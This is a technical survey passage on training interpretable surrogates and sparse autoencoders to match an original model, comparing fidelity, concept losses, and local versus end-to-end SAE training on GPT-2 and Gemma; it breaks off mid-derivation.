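Analysts labelled 2,643 transactions with the six concepts. Random forests trained on 1,934 of these then labelled the 460,000 training transactions, which were drawn from those with the most uncertain predictions from the retailer's earlier system. Fidelity here means one minus the average absolute difference between the two scores. Concept quality is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a transaction with the concept gets a higher prediction than one without it. Guessing gives 50 per cent.

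| Surrogate | Fidelity to LightGBM | Concept AUC | Fidelity to neural network | Concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 93.31 | – | 98.44 | – |
| Concepts only | – | 78.12 | – | 78.12 |
| Both, trained jointly | 91.43 | 76.43 | 97.10 | 77.16 |
| Both, gradient blocked | 87.20 | 76.28 | 95.26 | 77.58 |
| Concepts first, then score | 88.07 | 78.12 | 94.73 | 78.12 |

Joint training gained 3.4 points of fidelity to LightGBM and lost 1.7 points of AUC compared with training in two stages. The loss may be partly noise, because the AUC comes from 506 transactions and the rarest concept applies to only about 11 per cent of labelled transactions, or perhaps 57 in the test set. In a search over about 400 models, weights near $\rho = 0.5$ gave most of the best compromises.

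A fidelity of 91.4 per cent still leaves an average difference of 8.6 percentage points between the two scores. If the black box's scores cluster together, even a surrogate that always gives the same score could do well on this measure. The measure also covers only transactions as they occurred. An analyst may want to know what score the black box would have given if the delivery address had looked normal, but the surrogate was not trained to answer that question.

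### Agreement on edited inputs

Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, put such questions into the training loss. They used CEBaB, a benchmark of restaurant reviews with star ratings. Its creators had crowdworkers rewrite 2,299 reviews to change one thing at a time, such as the opinion of the service, which produced 15,089 texts in all. The original model $\mathcal N$ is a frozen sentiment classifier, and the surrogate $\mathcal P$ is a "causal proxy model". The first loss term covers the reviews as written:

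$$L_{\text{mimic}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathcal N(x),\, \mathcal P(x)\big).$$

CE is the cross-entropy with soft targets. The second term covers a change in one concept. If $x'$ is the rewritten review and $t$ is a learned token that stands for "service: positive", then

$$L_{\text{IN}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathcal N(x'),\, \mathcal P(x;\, t)\big).$$

The surrogate gets the old review plus the token, and has to predict what the original would output for the new review.

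Another version does without the token. Wu and colleagues reserve part of the surrogate's hidden state, $H$, for each concept. While the surrogate processes the old review, they overwrite the service part with its value from some other review that praises the service:

$$L_{\text{HI}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathcal N(x'),\, \mathcal P_{H \leftarrow H_s}(x)\big).$$

Here $H_s$ is the value from the other review. This value is the surrogate's only indication that the service has changed, so training forces the surrogate to store the relevant information in that part of its state. This makes the surrogate easier to interpret, but the loss does not use the original model's hidden states.

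Each surrogate trains on a weighted sum of $L_{\text{mimic}}$ and one of the other two terms. All the targets are outputs of the original model. The human contribution is the choice of pairs, either 19,684 pairs with a rewritten review or 74,574 pairs of real reviews that match on every concept but one. Pairs of real reviews are easier to collect but less precise. The two reviews also differ in wording and detail, so the original model's predictions may differ for reasons unrelated to the service.

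Wu and colleagues report that both versions achieved the best results on CEBaB at the time, with either kind of pair. They suggest deploying the surrogate in place of the original model, because both versions also predicted sentiment about as well as the original.

The surrogates achieved this without a task loss. That is expected, because a model that agrees with an accurate model must also be fairly accurate. If the original is right on 90 per cent of inputs and the surrogate agrees with it on 97 per cent, the surrogate is right on at least 87 per cent. Labels are needed only if the surrogate should be more accurate than the original, or if it can't match the original closely enough.

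### Concept wrappers

A surrogate can also reuse most of the original network, which makes it similar to a modified model. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a "concept wrapper" computes one vector for each human concept from the last hidden layer of a frozen network. The vector's length represents whether the concept is present, and its direction represents how it appears in this case. A new output layer computes the answer from these vectors alone.

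The loss is a weighted sum of a task loss and a concept classification loss, each with a weight of 1, and four alignment losses, each with a weight of 0.1. The alignment losses all use the new layer's outputs after some edit to the concept vectors.

| Alignment loss | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Necessity | The output before and after swapping an absent concept's vector for one it might have if present |
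| Sufficiency | The target output, and the output with all vectors at zero plus the separate effect of each present concept |
| Independence | The effect of switching on all concepts together, and the sum of their separate effects |
| Presence | The size of each present concept's effect, and an equal share of the total effect |

The presence loss applies only when a concept falls short of its share. Sufficiency is the only one of the four that uses a target from outside the wrapper, and that target varies by task. In the two control tasks, flying an aircraft in formation and driving a car round a track, the targets appear to be the frozen policy's own actions, so the task loss serves as a consistency loss. In bird classification, the target is the species label, and no term in the loss rewards the wrapper for repeating the original classifier's mistakes.

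Rountree and colleagues then measured what share of the effect on the output came from concepts that were present. In the aircraft task, where two of the four concepts are present at any time, the share was 94.5 per cent with the alignment losses and 88.1 per cent without them. An earlier wrapper by Kenny and colleagues reached 50.0 per cent, as expected if all four concepts mattered equally whether present or not. Yet that wrapper matched the target actions slightly better than the new one and identified the concepts with 91 and 98 per cent accuracy.

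On the driving task, the new wrapper gave a cleaner explanation than the earlier one but fitted the target actions less closely. The present concept accounted for 89.8 per cent of the effect, compared with 33.1 per cent in the earlier wrapper, but the squared error against the target actions was 0.0419, compared with 0.0015. Using concept vectors of 16 numbers instead of one, and a wider encoder, reduced the new wrapper's error to 0.0025 but also reduced the present concept's share to 75.3 per cent. If the targets are the original policy's actions, the version with the cleanest explanation agreed with that policy much less closely than the earlier wrapper did.

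A placebo test gives more reason to doubt that accuracy and agreement are enough. Rountree and colleagues added a placebo concept to the aircraft task. Without the alignment losses, the placebo carried 98.2 per cent of the effect on the output, yet the error against the target actions was no higher than usual, and accuracy on the real concepts stayed at 95.7 and 99.4 per cent. Anyone who looked only at the error and accuracy would have accepted the wrapper, although its real concepts had almost no influence on its actions. The alignment losses cut the placebo's share to 28.2 per cent, which is still large for a concept that should have no effect.

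Mistakes in the concept labels do similar damage. When Rountree and colleagues corrupted 10 per cent of the labels, the share from present concepts fell from 97.3 to 71.6 per cent, while concept accuracy barely changed. ConceptDistil's training labels came from random forests with an AUC of only 75.7 per cent, so its concept weights may be less trustworthy than its fidelity suggests.

### Language models with a residual channel

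No list of concepts covers everything a language model needs to predict the next word. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, trained small language models from scratch on simple stories, using 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. A model that predicted from the concepts alone had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model of similar size. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, so the concept-only model's cross-entropy was more than 2.3 nats per token higher. The usual remedy is a residual channel, a second path for the information that the concepts miss.

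The largest model of this kind is Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs describes in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). It has 8 billion parameters, with more than 33,000 labelled concepts between the transformer and the output layer. Each logit is an exact sum of contributions, so a reader can see how much each concept added. Its average benchmark performance is within about 10 per cent of that of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. In smaller runs, Madsen and colleagues found that the concepts reduced performance by a small amount that did not grow with scale.

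But exact sums don't make a model easy to read. Barbiero and colleagues left Steerling-8B's unlabelled concepts out of the calculation and found that the next-token prediction depended almost entirely on about 500 of the 33,000 labelled ones. That is still far more than a person can check for every token, and cutting the number to 16 made the predictions worse.

A residual channel can also stop the concept part from learning. This happens when the residual predicts a token more easily than the concepts do, and changing a concept then has little effect on the output. Barbiero and colleagues designed the ICRM model to prevent this. In the simplest case, its logits are the sum of an interpretable part $F(c)$, computed from the concepts $c$, and a residual $r(z)$, computed from the model's internal representation $z$. ICRM must meet two conditions, isolation and consistency.

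Isolation means that the residual can't influence the interpretable part. $F$ trains on its own task loss, as though the residual didn't exist. The residual then trains to correct the sum,

$$\mathcal L\big(\mathrm{sg}[F(c)] + r(z),\; y\big),$$

where sg, for stop-gradient, means that the program treats $F(c)$ as a constant. Consistency means that the full model $f$ responds to a change in the concepts exactly as $F$ does:

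$$f(c', z) - f(c, z) = F(c') - F(c).$$

If switching off "animal" lowers the interpretable part's logit for "cat" by 0.5, it must lower the full model's logit for "cat" by the same amount. ICRM guarantees isolation through its architecture but only encourages consistency through its training loss.

This differs from the consistency loss in the general objective because ICRM has no original model. Its transformer trains together with the concept layer, and the full model and its interpretable part both learn from the true next tokens. ICRM therefore has no earlier model's mistakes to reproduce and can explain only itself. The reference $F$ changes during training, but isolation stops the residual from shifting it, much as freezing the original prevents collapse in other set-ups.

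The condition also compares responses to a change, not the predictions themselves. $F$ and $f$ can satisfy it perfectly while giving the next token very different probabilities, and in practice they do. With its residual switched off, ICRM had a perplexity in the same range as the concepts-only model. The residual therefore closes most of the gap of more than 2.3 nats. Someone using ICRM can learn how the output would change if a concept changed, but often not why the model chose a particular word.

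With the residual on, ICRM had the lowest perplexity of the four interpretable models that Barbiero and colleagues trained. They claim in their abstract that such models match ordinary ones, but in their results they make the weaker claim that residuals close most of the gap.

Consistency made a clearer difference in interventions on concepts. With an unconstrained residual, the average effect on the next-token distribution was about a third of the effect in the model with concepts alone. ICRM's effect was about twice that of the model with the unconstrained residual, and it stayed the same with ICRM's residual on or off. In ICRM, as in the model with concepts alone, switching a group of concepts from 0 to 1 more than doubled the probability of the tokens associated with it. A small model built like Steerling had the weakest average effect but the sharpest contrast between suppressing and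 adding a group. That comparison is uneven because Steerling's design requires adding concept vectors in the early layers. All these models had fewer than 10 million parameters, so the results may not hold for a model the size of Steerling-8B.

### Where the labels and the original disagree

None of these methods trains a single output on both the true label and the prediction of a separate original model. Training a surrogate's output on both, as Hinton and colleagues' loss does, pushes it toward a mixture of the two targets, which is a problem wherever the original model is wrong.

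Take a task with two classes, and an input to which the original gives the wrong class a probability $p$ above one half. The mixture gives the wrong class a probability of $\lambda p/(1+\lambda)$. The surrogate's target repeats the mistake only if this exceeds one half, which requires

$$\lambda > \frac{1}{2p-1}.$$

For the target to preserve a mistake by the original, the balance weight must exceed 1.1 if the original gave its wrong answer a probability of 0.95, 1.7 if it gave 0.8, and 5 if it gave 0.6. With a weight of 1 or less, the target contradicts every mistake the original makes. A surrogate flexible enough to match this target would agree with the original exactly when the original is right.

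A simpler surrogate must average over similar inputs, which helps with isolated mistakes but not with systematic ones. Suppose a fraud detector scores purchases from one district at 0.8, although only 20 per cent of them are fraudulent. At $\lambda = 1$ the surrogate's target is 0.5, and at any lower $\lambda$ the surrogate classes these purchases as legitimate. An auditor using the surrogate to look for unfair treatment would miss the detector's bias.

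High overall agreement can hide a surrogate's failure to reproduce the original's mistakes. If the original is right on 90 per cent of inputs, a surrogate that is always right agrees with it on all of those inputs and on none of its mistakes. On Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease data, the network's accuracy was 84.5 per cent, so a perfect classifier would have had a fidelity of 84.5 per cent, barely below the lowest fidelity among their trees. Researchers should therefore report agreement separately for the inputs that the original gets wrong.

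Comparisons of large language models provide evidence of the same confusion. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked when measurements on an open model support claims about a closed one. They compared the predictions and attributions of eleven models from four families, where an attribution measures how much removing part of the input changes a prediction. Models agreed much more on predictions than on attributions. The gap narrowed once the researchers took the true answer into account, and it reversed on inputs where both models were right. They suggest that overall agreement partly reflects shared answers rather than similar levels of confidence. These models were not trained to match one another, so the size of the gap may be different for surrogates that are. But a task loss makes this sort of agreement more likely, because it rewards the surrogate for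 being right whether or not its reasons match the original's.

The task loss therefore suits a surrogate that will replace the original and only has to explain its own decisions. Concept labels distort an explanation of the original less, because they determine which concepts the explanation uses, not which prediction it must reach.

### Surrogates that fall short without any labels

Dropping the task loss doesn't ensure that the surrogate agrees with the original model. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton and colleagues found that student networks often fail to match their teachers even when they have the capacity to. Low fidelity therefore doesn't prove that the readable format was too restrictive.

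ConceptDistil's results can be used to roughly separate the two causes. Bento and colleagues also trained surrogates with up to nine layers on the black box's score alone, without concepts. The best of these differed from LightGBM's score by 6.7 points on average, compared with 8.6 points for the surrogate with concepts, so requiring concepts accounts for only about 1.9 points of the disagreement. For the neural network, the corresponding figures were 1.6 and 2.9 points. Bento and colleagues think the network was easier to copy because the surrogates were also neural networks. If so, the surrogate's architecture affected fidelity to LightGBM more than the requirement for readable concepts did, and no balance weight would have made up the difference.

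## The view that the component should be trained on the original model's outputs

An SAE inserted into the original model leaves all the other layers in place, so it avoids the architecture mismatch that probably held back ConceptDistil's surrogates. It is still an open question what the SAE should learn to match, and Braun and colleagues argue for the original model's output distribution. They use no true labels, and the purest version of their method also drops the activation reconstruction loss.

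### Large directions and useful directions

Braun and colleagues argue that minimizing squared error, as standard SAE training does, is the wrong goal, because a feature's effect on that error may have little to do with its effect on the model's predictions. They want functionally important features, meaning those that matter for explaining the network's behaviour on the training distribution.

A standard approximation makes the difference between the two losses clear. Let $e = \hat a - a$ be the reconstruction error and $J$ the matrix of derivatives of the output logits with respect to the activation. For small errors,

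$$\text{squared error} = e^\top e, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top F e, \qquad F = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^\top\big) J .$$

Squared error counts an error in every direction equally. The KL divergence weights each direction by how strongly the output responds to it. (To this order of approximation, it doesn't matter which distribution comes first.)

Suppose the activations vary along only two directions, and the component can represent only one of them. Direction A has a variance of 100 but barely affects the output, with a weight in $F$ of 0.0002. Direction B has a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.4.

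| Component keeps | Squared error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Direction A | 1 | 0.20 |
| Direction B | 100 | 0.01 |

Training on squared error keeps A, and training on KL keeps B.

Braun and colleagues found a direction of this kind in GPT-2 small. Activations before layer 10 vary most along it, mainly because they are enormous at the first token of each text. An SAE trained partly on the output distribution reproduced this component almost perfectly at the first token (a correlation of 0.996) but poorly everywhere else (0.262). To test whether the component mattered at later positions, they replaced it at each of them with its value from some other text. This changed the model's output by a KL of only 0.01, less than for any other direction among the 30 with the most variance. The SAE trained on squared error still reproduced the component faithfully. It had 593 features in a cluster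 that pointed away from this direction, compared with two in the other SAE. That cluster accounts for only a small part of the difference in the number of features the two SAEs used, which was about 8,000.

Earlier work had shown that larger SAE dictionaries tend to split features into narrower and narrower ones. In the limit, a dictionary could give each data point its own entry. An SAE therefore never has room for every feature, and the training loss determines which ones it leaves out. This would not matter if activations consisted of a small, fixed set of features, because a large enough SAE would learn them all.

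However, the definition of functional importance depends on the training text. A direction that affects predictions only in rare situations contributes almost nothing to the average KL, so an SAE trained on KL may drop it. An SAE trained on squared error would keep such a direction if it were large, so someone looking for behaviour that ordinary web text seldom triggers might prefer squared error.

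### One training step

To train an SAE on outputs, Braun and colleagues repeat the following steps, with 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each batch:

1. Run the original model on the text. Keep the activation $a$ at the chosen layer and the output distribution $p$ at every position.
2. Feed $a$ into the SAE to get the feature strengths $z$ and the reconstruction $\hat a$.
3. Put $\hat a$ in place of $a$ and run the remaining layers, which gives the modified model's output distribution $q$.
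4. Compute the KL divergence between $q$ and $p$, and add the sparsity penalty on $z$.
5. Pass the gradient back through the remaining layers to the SAE, and update only the SAE's weights.

The later layers stay frozen, but the gradient still has to pass through them because it depends on how they turn a change in $\hat a$ into a change in the output. The SAE also replaces the activations at all positions of a sequence together. Attention carries information forward, so a poor reconstruction at one position can worsen the predictions at later positions. The KL loss includes this effect, while the usual squared error measures the error in each activation separately.

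### The three losses

Braun and colleagues compared three losses. In the notation used so far, these are

$$L_{\text{local}} = \|a - \hat a\|_2^2 + \phi \|z\|_1,$$

$$L_{\text{e2e}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) + \phi\|z\|_1,$$

$$L_{\text{e2e+downstream}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) + \phi\|z\|_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \big\|\hat a^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\big\|_2^2 .$$

Here $l$ is the layer with the SAE, $L$ is the number of layers, and $a^{(k)}$ and $\hat a^{(k)}$ are the activations at a later layer $k$ in the original and modified models. SAEs trained with these losses are called local, end-to-end and downstream SAEs below.

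The downstream loss compares activations at every layer after the SAE, but not at the SAE's own layer. The SAE can therefore discard information that later layers don't use, but the loss rises if it changes their activations a lot. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that this loss may also bring back some unimportant features, because it too is a squared error. They set $\beta$ to 2.5 for SAEs at layers 2 and 6 and to 0.05 at layer 10, halved the KL term in their code, and did not search much for better weights.

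### Results on GPT-2 small

They trained SAEs on the residual stream before layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small. Each SAE was trained on 400,000 samples of web text, each 1,024 tokens long, for a total of about 410 million tokens. Its dictionary had 60 times as many entries as the residual stream has dimensions. For each training loss, they varied the sparsity coefficient and plotted the increase in cross-entropy against L0.

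At layer 6, both kinds of output-trained SAE increased cross-entropy less than 45 per cent as much as a local SAE with the same L0, for L0 between 50 and 300. None of the three losses uses labels, so the cross-entropy increase is a fairer measure here than it would be with a task loss.

The comparison can also go the other way, with SAEs that do about equal damage.

| Layer | SAE | L0 | Cross-entropy increase | Features in use |
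|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Local | 73.5 | 0.016 | 41,000 |
| 2 | End-to-end | 33.4 | 0.020 | 22,000 |
| 2 | Downstream | 36.2 | 0.015 | 18,000 |
| 6 | Local | 69.4 | 0.145 | 26,000 |
| 6 | End-to-end | 27.5 | 0.144 | 22,000 |
| 6 | Downstream | 36.8 | 0.125 | 15,000 |
| 10 | Local | 162.7 | 0.122 | 33,000 |
| 10 | End-to-end | 62.3 | 0.131 | 25,000 |
| 10 | Downstream | 70.2 | 0.144 | 25,000 |

At layer 6, the local SAE has about 69 active features per token, compared with 27.5 for the end-to-end SAE and 36.8 for the downstream SAE. The layer 10 rows slightly overstate the newer methods' advantage, because their SAEs also increased cross-entropy slightly more. When Braun and colleagues matched SAEs by L0 instead, a local SAE at layer 10 with 74.9 active features increased cross-entropy by 0.202. The increases for the end-to-end and downstream SAEs in the table were 65 and 71 per cent as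 large, with somewhat fewer active features. The gain at layer 10 is therefore real, but smaller than at layer 6.

The advantage doesn't seem to come from extra computation or a poorly tuned baseline. Local SAEs barely improved with a larger dictionary or twice the training data. Braun and colleagues also chose the architecture and training settings to suit local SAEs, then reused them for the other two kinds of SAE.

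The number of features in use is weaker evidence. It falls when the learning rate rises, whichever loss is used, and it tends to be lower in runs with larger gradients. At layer 6, the average gradient of the downstream SAE was about 27 times that of the local SAE. Some of the difference between 26,000 and 15,000 features may therefore come from the size of the training steps rather than from what the loss measures.

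The dictionaries did differ as the argument implies, at least in places. The local SAE at layer 6 had separate features for "by" in phrases like "led by", "killed by" and "Posted by", while the downstream SAE's features responded to "by" or "from" in many contexts. A typical feature was also more similar to its nearest neighbour in the local SAE, which suggests more feature splitting. But in a cluster devoted mostly to line breaks and the marker between documents, the downstream SAE had 48 features and the local SAE had two, so training on outputs evidently makes some distinctions finer and others coarser.

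The downstream SAEs scored at least as well as the local ones in automated tests of how well a language model could explain the features. Braun and colleagues concede that downstream SAEs take longer to train. On one A100 graphics processor, training time rose from 3 hours 45 minutes to about 12 and a half hours at layer 2, and from 5 hours 19 minutes to a little over 10 hours at layer 10. That is roughly 2 to 3.5 times as long, with the largest increase for early layers, where local training can skip most of the network.

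### The same output by another route

Braun and colleagues also raise a more serious objection to their own method, that the modified model might produce the right output through a different computation. For example, the SAE could learn a feature that relies on a transformation in a later layer that the original model never uses, or uses for something else. Freezing the weights doesn't rule this out, since the same weights can do different things with different inputs.

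Their measurements suggest the worry is justified. At layer 6, the end-to-end SAE and the local SAE increased cross-entropy by almost exactly the same amount, but the end-to-end SAE had a much larger squared error at every later layer. The same was true of the SAEs at layers 2 and 10.

Some of this error is a difference in scale. Before a module in GPT-2 reads the residual stream, layer normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size, so an activation at a third of its original length has much the same effect on the next module. The sparsity penalty falls whenever the feature strengths shrink. An SAE trained only on KL and sparsity can therefore shrink its output with little increase in KL. At layer 6, excluding the first token, the end-to-end SAE's reconstructions had on average 31 per cent of the original length, compared with 56 per cent for the downstream SAE and 92 per cent for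 the local one.

Shrinking does some harm, because each later module adds its output to the stream at roughly normal size, which upsets the balance between old and new information. But it explains only part of the mismatch in later layers. When Braun and colleagues normalised the activations before comparing them, the end-to-end SAE looked much better, but it still reproduced later layers less well than the other SAEs. Its reconstructions also pointed in less accurate directions.

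A second problem is that two end-to-end SAEs trained with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data, learned quite different features, although their L0 and cross-entropy increase were almost the same. Two local SAEs trained with different seeds learned similar features. The approximation above offers a likely reason. If the output does not respond to some direction, that direction has zero weight in $F$, and the SAE can add any amount of it to a feature without changing the KL. Many dictionaries then achieve the same loss, and the starting weights determine which one the training finds.

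This is probably the worst result in the paper for someone trying to explain the original model, because a feature that disappears when the seed changes is hard to defend as part of how that model works. The feature may still be part of an accurate description of the modified model.

Adding the downstream term largely fixed both problems. At layer 6, the downstream SAE had about half as many active features as the local SAE, yet its error at later layers was very close to the local SAE's, and its features were similar across seeds. Many of these features also resembled features in the local SAE, although a sizeable group did not. The downstream SAE was somewhat less sparse than the end-to-end SAE, but it damaged the predictions less. These results give little reason to train on KL alone.

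However, closeness to the local SAE is a modest standard, because the later activations with the local SAE in place differ from the original model's. The shrinkage at layer 6 also means that the modified model's later layers still receive a distorted activation, which they then bring back towards normal.

### Goodhart's law

Researchers used the increase in cross-entropy to judge SAEs before anyone trained them directly on a similar quantity. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Braun and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that interpretability research should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance. If so, it is right to optimise the quantities that measure this. They list the cross-entropy difference, the KL divergence and the error at later layers among these quantities.

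The reply works for one use of these numbers, finding out how much the predictions change when the SAE replaces the activation. The KL divergence on new text measures that change directly, and training the SAE on KL divergence can't make the measurement misleading.

But people also took a small cross-entropy increase as a sign that an SAE had found the features the network uses, and the reply fails for that use. The layer 6 results illustrate Goodhart's law. A local SAE and an end-to-end SAE increased cross-entropy by 0.145 and 0.144, but only the local SAE's features reappeared when the seed changed. Karvonen likewise found that, at similar cross-entropy, SAEs trained end to end did notably worse on several tests of whether features isolate particular concepts. He thinks the order of the training data may be the cause, but says the features might also be closer to the model's real computation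 and harder to interpret.

Adding the downstream term makes the error at later layers part of the loss, so a low error there is less informative than it would be for a local SAE, which never trained on those layers. Similarity across seeds is better evidence that the downstream term helped, because it does not appear in any of the three losses.

The reply is also weaker for cross-entropy than for KL, because a modified model can lower its cross-entropy by departing from the original. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) report that replacing activations in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with SAE reconstructions that use 64 active features reduced cross-entropy by 0.20 nats. They attribute this to the SAE removing parts of the activation that are irrelevant to the prediction. However, their method uses the true next token to choose which layer's activation to replace, so the choice may reveal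 some information about that token.

The Goodhart's law objection also assumes that agreement in outputs was a good measure of the features to start with, which is doubtful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which some parts stayed frozen. The frozen versions had similar cross-entropy and KL divergence, even though they had not learned meaningful features. If that result holds up, agreement in outputs was never strong evidence about features, so training on it loses less evidence than Goodhart's law suggests.

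### End-to-end training on newer models

Braun and colleagues, who published their results in 2024, tested only one other model, TinyStories-1M, which is even smaller, with a million parameters. The output-trained SAEs again needed fewer features there. Karvonen tried end-to-end training on the more recent Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, and on the smaller Pythia-160M, using 500 million tokens for each SAE. Unlike Braun and colleagues, he used TopK SAEs and combined the KL with squared error at the SAE's own layer, a term they had deliberately left out.

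Karvonen's results on Gemma depended on sparsity. With 160 active features per token, training on squared error alone did as well as end-to-end training or slightly better, whereas on GPT-2 small, training on outputs had kept its advantage up to 300 active features. Karvonen suggests that squared error is an easier objective and may be sufficient when the SAE has plenty of active features. TopK may matter too, because it fixes the number of active features without a sparsity penalty. That penalty shrinks feature strengths, an error that training on outputs can correct. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, also replaced the sparsity penalty with TopK when they trained end-to-end SAEs, to match the sparsity of the SAEs they compared them with.

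One of the problems from GPT-2 small reappeared on Gemma. Karvonen took an existing SAE with 80 active features and trained it further, either on KL alone or on KL and squared error together. The two versions predicted text equally well, but the one trained on KL alone had a much larger activation error. He thinks this happens because several paths through the model can plausibly lead to the same output.

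The extra computation is also a much bigger problem for large models. Each step of end-to-end training needs a run of the original model, a run of the modified model and a backward pass, which Karvonen estimates take four times as much computation in total as one ordinary run. Local training can stop each run at the SAE's layer, which halves the computation for a middle layer, and can reuse the same stored activations for many SAEs. Karvonen calculates that training six SAEs at the middle layer end-to-end could take up to 48 times as much computation to produce the activations as training them locally. End-to-end training also rules out shuffling activations from different texts, a common way to make SAE training work better, because the later layers need whole sequences.

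Perhaps for these reasons, large releases still train on activations. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models, all trained to reconstruct activations. Its developers removed extremely large activations from the training data to keep that objective stable. This addresses the most extreme cases of the problem Braun and colleagues described, but it does not favour the directions that the model uses.

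*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a compromise that avoids running the later layers. It adds a loss meant to preserve what separate decoders can read from an activation. Its main experiment, again on GPT-2 small, uses the smallest weight on this loss that reduces the decoders' distortion by at least 10 per cent while keeping the activation error within 1 per cent of what training on squared error alone gives. But the method's mathematical guarantee covers only those decoders, so it doesn't ensure that the original model's own frozen layers can use the reconstruction, which end-to-end training optimises for directly.

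## The view that the component should be trained on activations, with output matching at the end

End-to-end training takes far more compute than training on activations, and most of the extra compute may be unnecessary. Karvonen proposes training an SAE on squared activation error for nearly the whole run and adding the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens. His results suggest that training on squared error produces suitable features, and that the brief KL stage then makes the reconstructions work better in the original model.

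### What local training saves

Karvonen's figure of 48, for six SAEs at the middle layer, comes from multiplying three savings. Let one run of the whole model over a batch of text cost one unit. Local training needs half a unit, once, for all six SAEs. End-to-end training needs four units for each SAE, two for the forward runs and two for the backward pass, or 24 in total:

$$\frac{24}{0.5} = 4 \times 2 \times 6 = 48.$$

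The factor of 4 comes from the extra passes, the 2 from stopping halfway, and the 6 from sharing the activations.

This is an upper limit, and an efficient program could use less compute. If the six SAEs train side by side, they can share one run of the original model. The modified model differs from the original only after the middle layer, so its run can start there. The backward pass can also stop at the SAE and skip the gradients for the frozen weights. By the same rough estimate, each SAE then adds half a unit for the forward pass and half a unit for the backward pass to the shared run, which brings the total down from 24 units to 7, still far more compute than local training needs.

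Storing activations saves even more when researchers train many SAEs at different times. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 counting the versions with different sparsity. They saved about 20 pebibytes (over 20 million gigabytes) of activations to disk, and calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs no more than a tenth as much as recomputing them. Storing the activations also let them retrain SAEs whenever they wanted and vary the sparsity separately from other settings.

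Not everyone can store that much. *Llama Scope* (2024) reports that the activations for one token of Llama-3.1-8B take up 4,096 times as much space as the token itself. Instead of storing them all, it ran the language model during training, put the activations in a buffer, shuffled them, and refilled the buffer whenever the SAEs had used half of it. This keeps the benefit of shuffling, but anyone who trains another SAE later has to compute the activations again.

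Shuffling should help because neighbouring tokens tend to have related activations, so a batch from one text gives the SAE less variety than a mixed batch. There is little evidence on how much it helps. Karvonen cites Lieberum and colleagues for the benefit, but they shuffled in groups of about a million activations and say they didn't systematically check whether a perfect shuffle would do better. In the short KL phase, which needs whole sequences, Karvonen compared batches of 2 and 32 sequences and found only minor differences in tests of feature quality. Related tokens seem to do little harm over 25 million tokens, though they could do more harm over a full training run.

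### A short phase of output matching

Braun and colleagues had already suggested that local SAEs could be good starting points for their downstream SAEs, because many of the features were similar. Karvonen uses a simpler method. He first trains on mean squared error (MSE) as usual, then spends the last 25 million tokens training on the average of the MSE and the KL divergence, rescaling the KL on every batch to match the MSE. Those tokens are 0.5 to 10 per cent of a typical training budget, which ranges from 250 million to 5 billion tokens.

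He tested this on SAEs he trained from scratch and on SAEs from an existing collection.

| Experiment | Model and SAE | KL phase |
|---|---|---|
| Short phase against full end-to-end training | Gemma-2-2B, TopK, 65,000 features, K = 20, 40, 80 and 160 | Last 25 million of 500 million tokens |
| The same on a smaller model | Pythia-160M, TopK, 16,000 features, K = 80 | Last 25 million of 500 million tokens |
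| Fine-tuning existing SAEs | Gemma-2-2B, TopK and ReLU, 16,000 and 65,000 features | 15 million further tokens |
| Fine-tuning against adapters | Gemma-2-2B, TopK, 65,000 features, K = 80 | 25 million further tokens |

The short phase cut the cross-entropy increase by 20 to 50 per cent. For example, an SAE that had raised cross-entropy by 0.10 nats would then raise it by 0.05 to 0.08. Both TopK and ReLU SAEs improved.

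On Gemma-2-2B, the short phase matched or beat full end-to-end training at K = 40, 80 and 160, in about half the time. It also did slightly better on Pythia-160M. At K = 160, training on squared error alone did as well as end-to-end training, and adding the short phase improved the result further. Karvonen did not include Braun and colleagues' downstream loss in the comparison.

At K = 20, the short phase did worse than end-to-end training. It had not converged, and Karvonen suggests it may need more data or a different learning rate. Another possibility is that the choice of features matters more when so few are active, and a short phase can't change the dictionary enough.

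The learning rate also makes the comparison harder to judge. In his main text, Karvonen says he lowered the learning rate steadily from $5 \times 10^{-5}$ to zero during the short phase, and that this decay was important. But his appendix gives a constant rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for the runs from scratch. If only the short phase had a decaying rate, some of its advantage over end-to-end training may have come from the decay.

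He did not stop the language model's runs early in the local phase, so the halved training time understates what the method could save. But each SAE needs its own KL training in the short phase, which adds compute. If one unit is now a run of the model over a million tokens, then for the six SAEs with 500 million tokens each, the shared local phase takes about 238 units and the six short phases take $6 \times 25 \times 4 = 600$, compared with 12,000 for end-to-end training. The method therefore reduces compute about 14-fold, not 48-fold, and the last 5 per cent of the tokens account for most of the compute that remains. With 5 billion tokens per SAE, the reduction rises to about 39-fold.

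There is a simple reason why a short phase can achieve so much. After long training on squared error, the SAE's weights $\theta$ are near a minimum of the MSE, where its gradient is close to zero. The KL's gradient $g$ is generally not zero there. For a small change $\delta$ in the weights, with $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the MSE,

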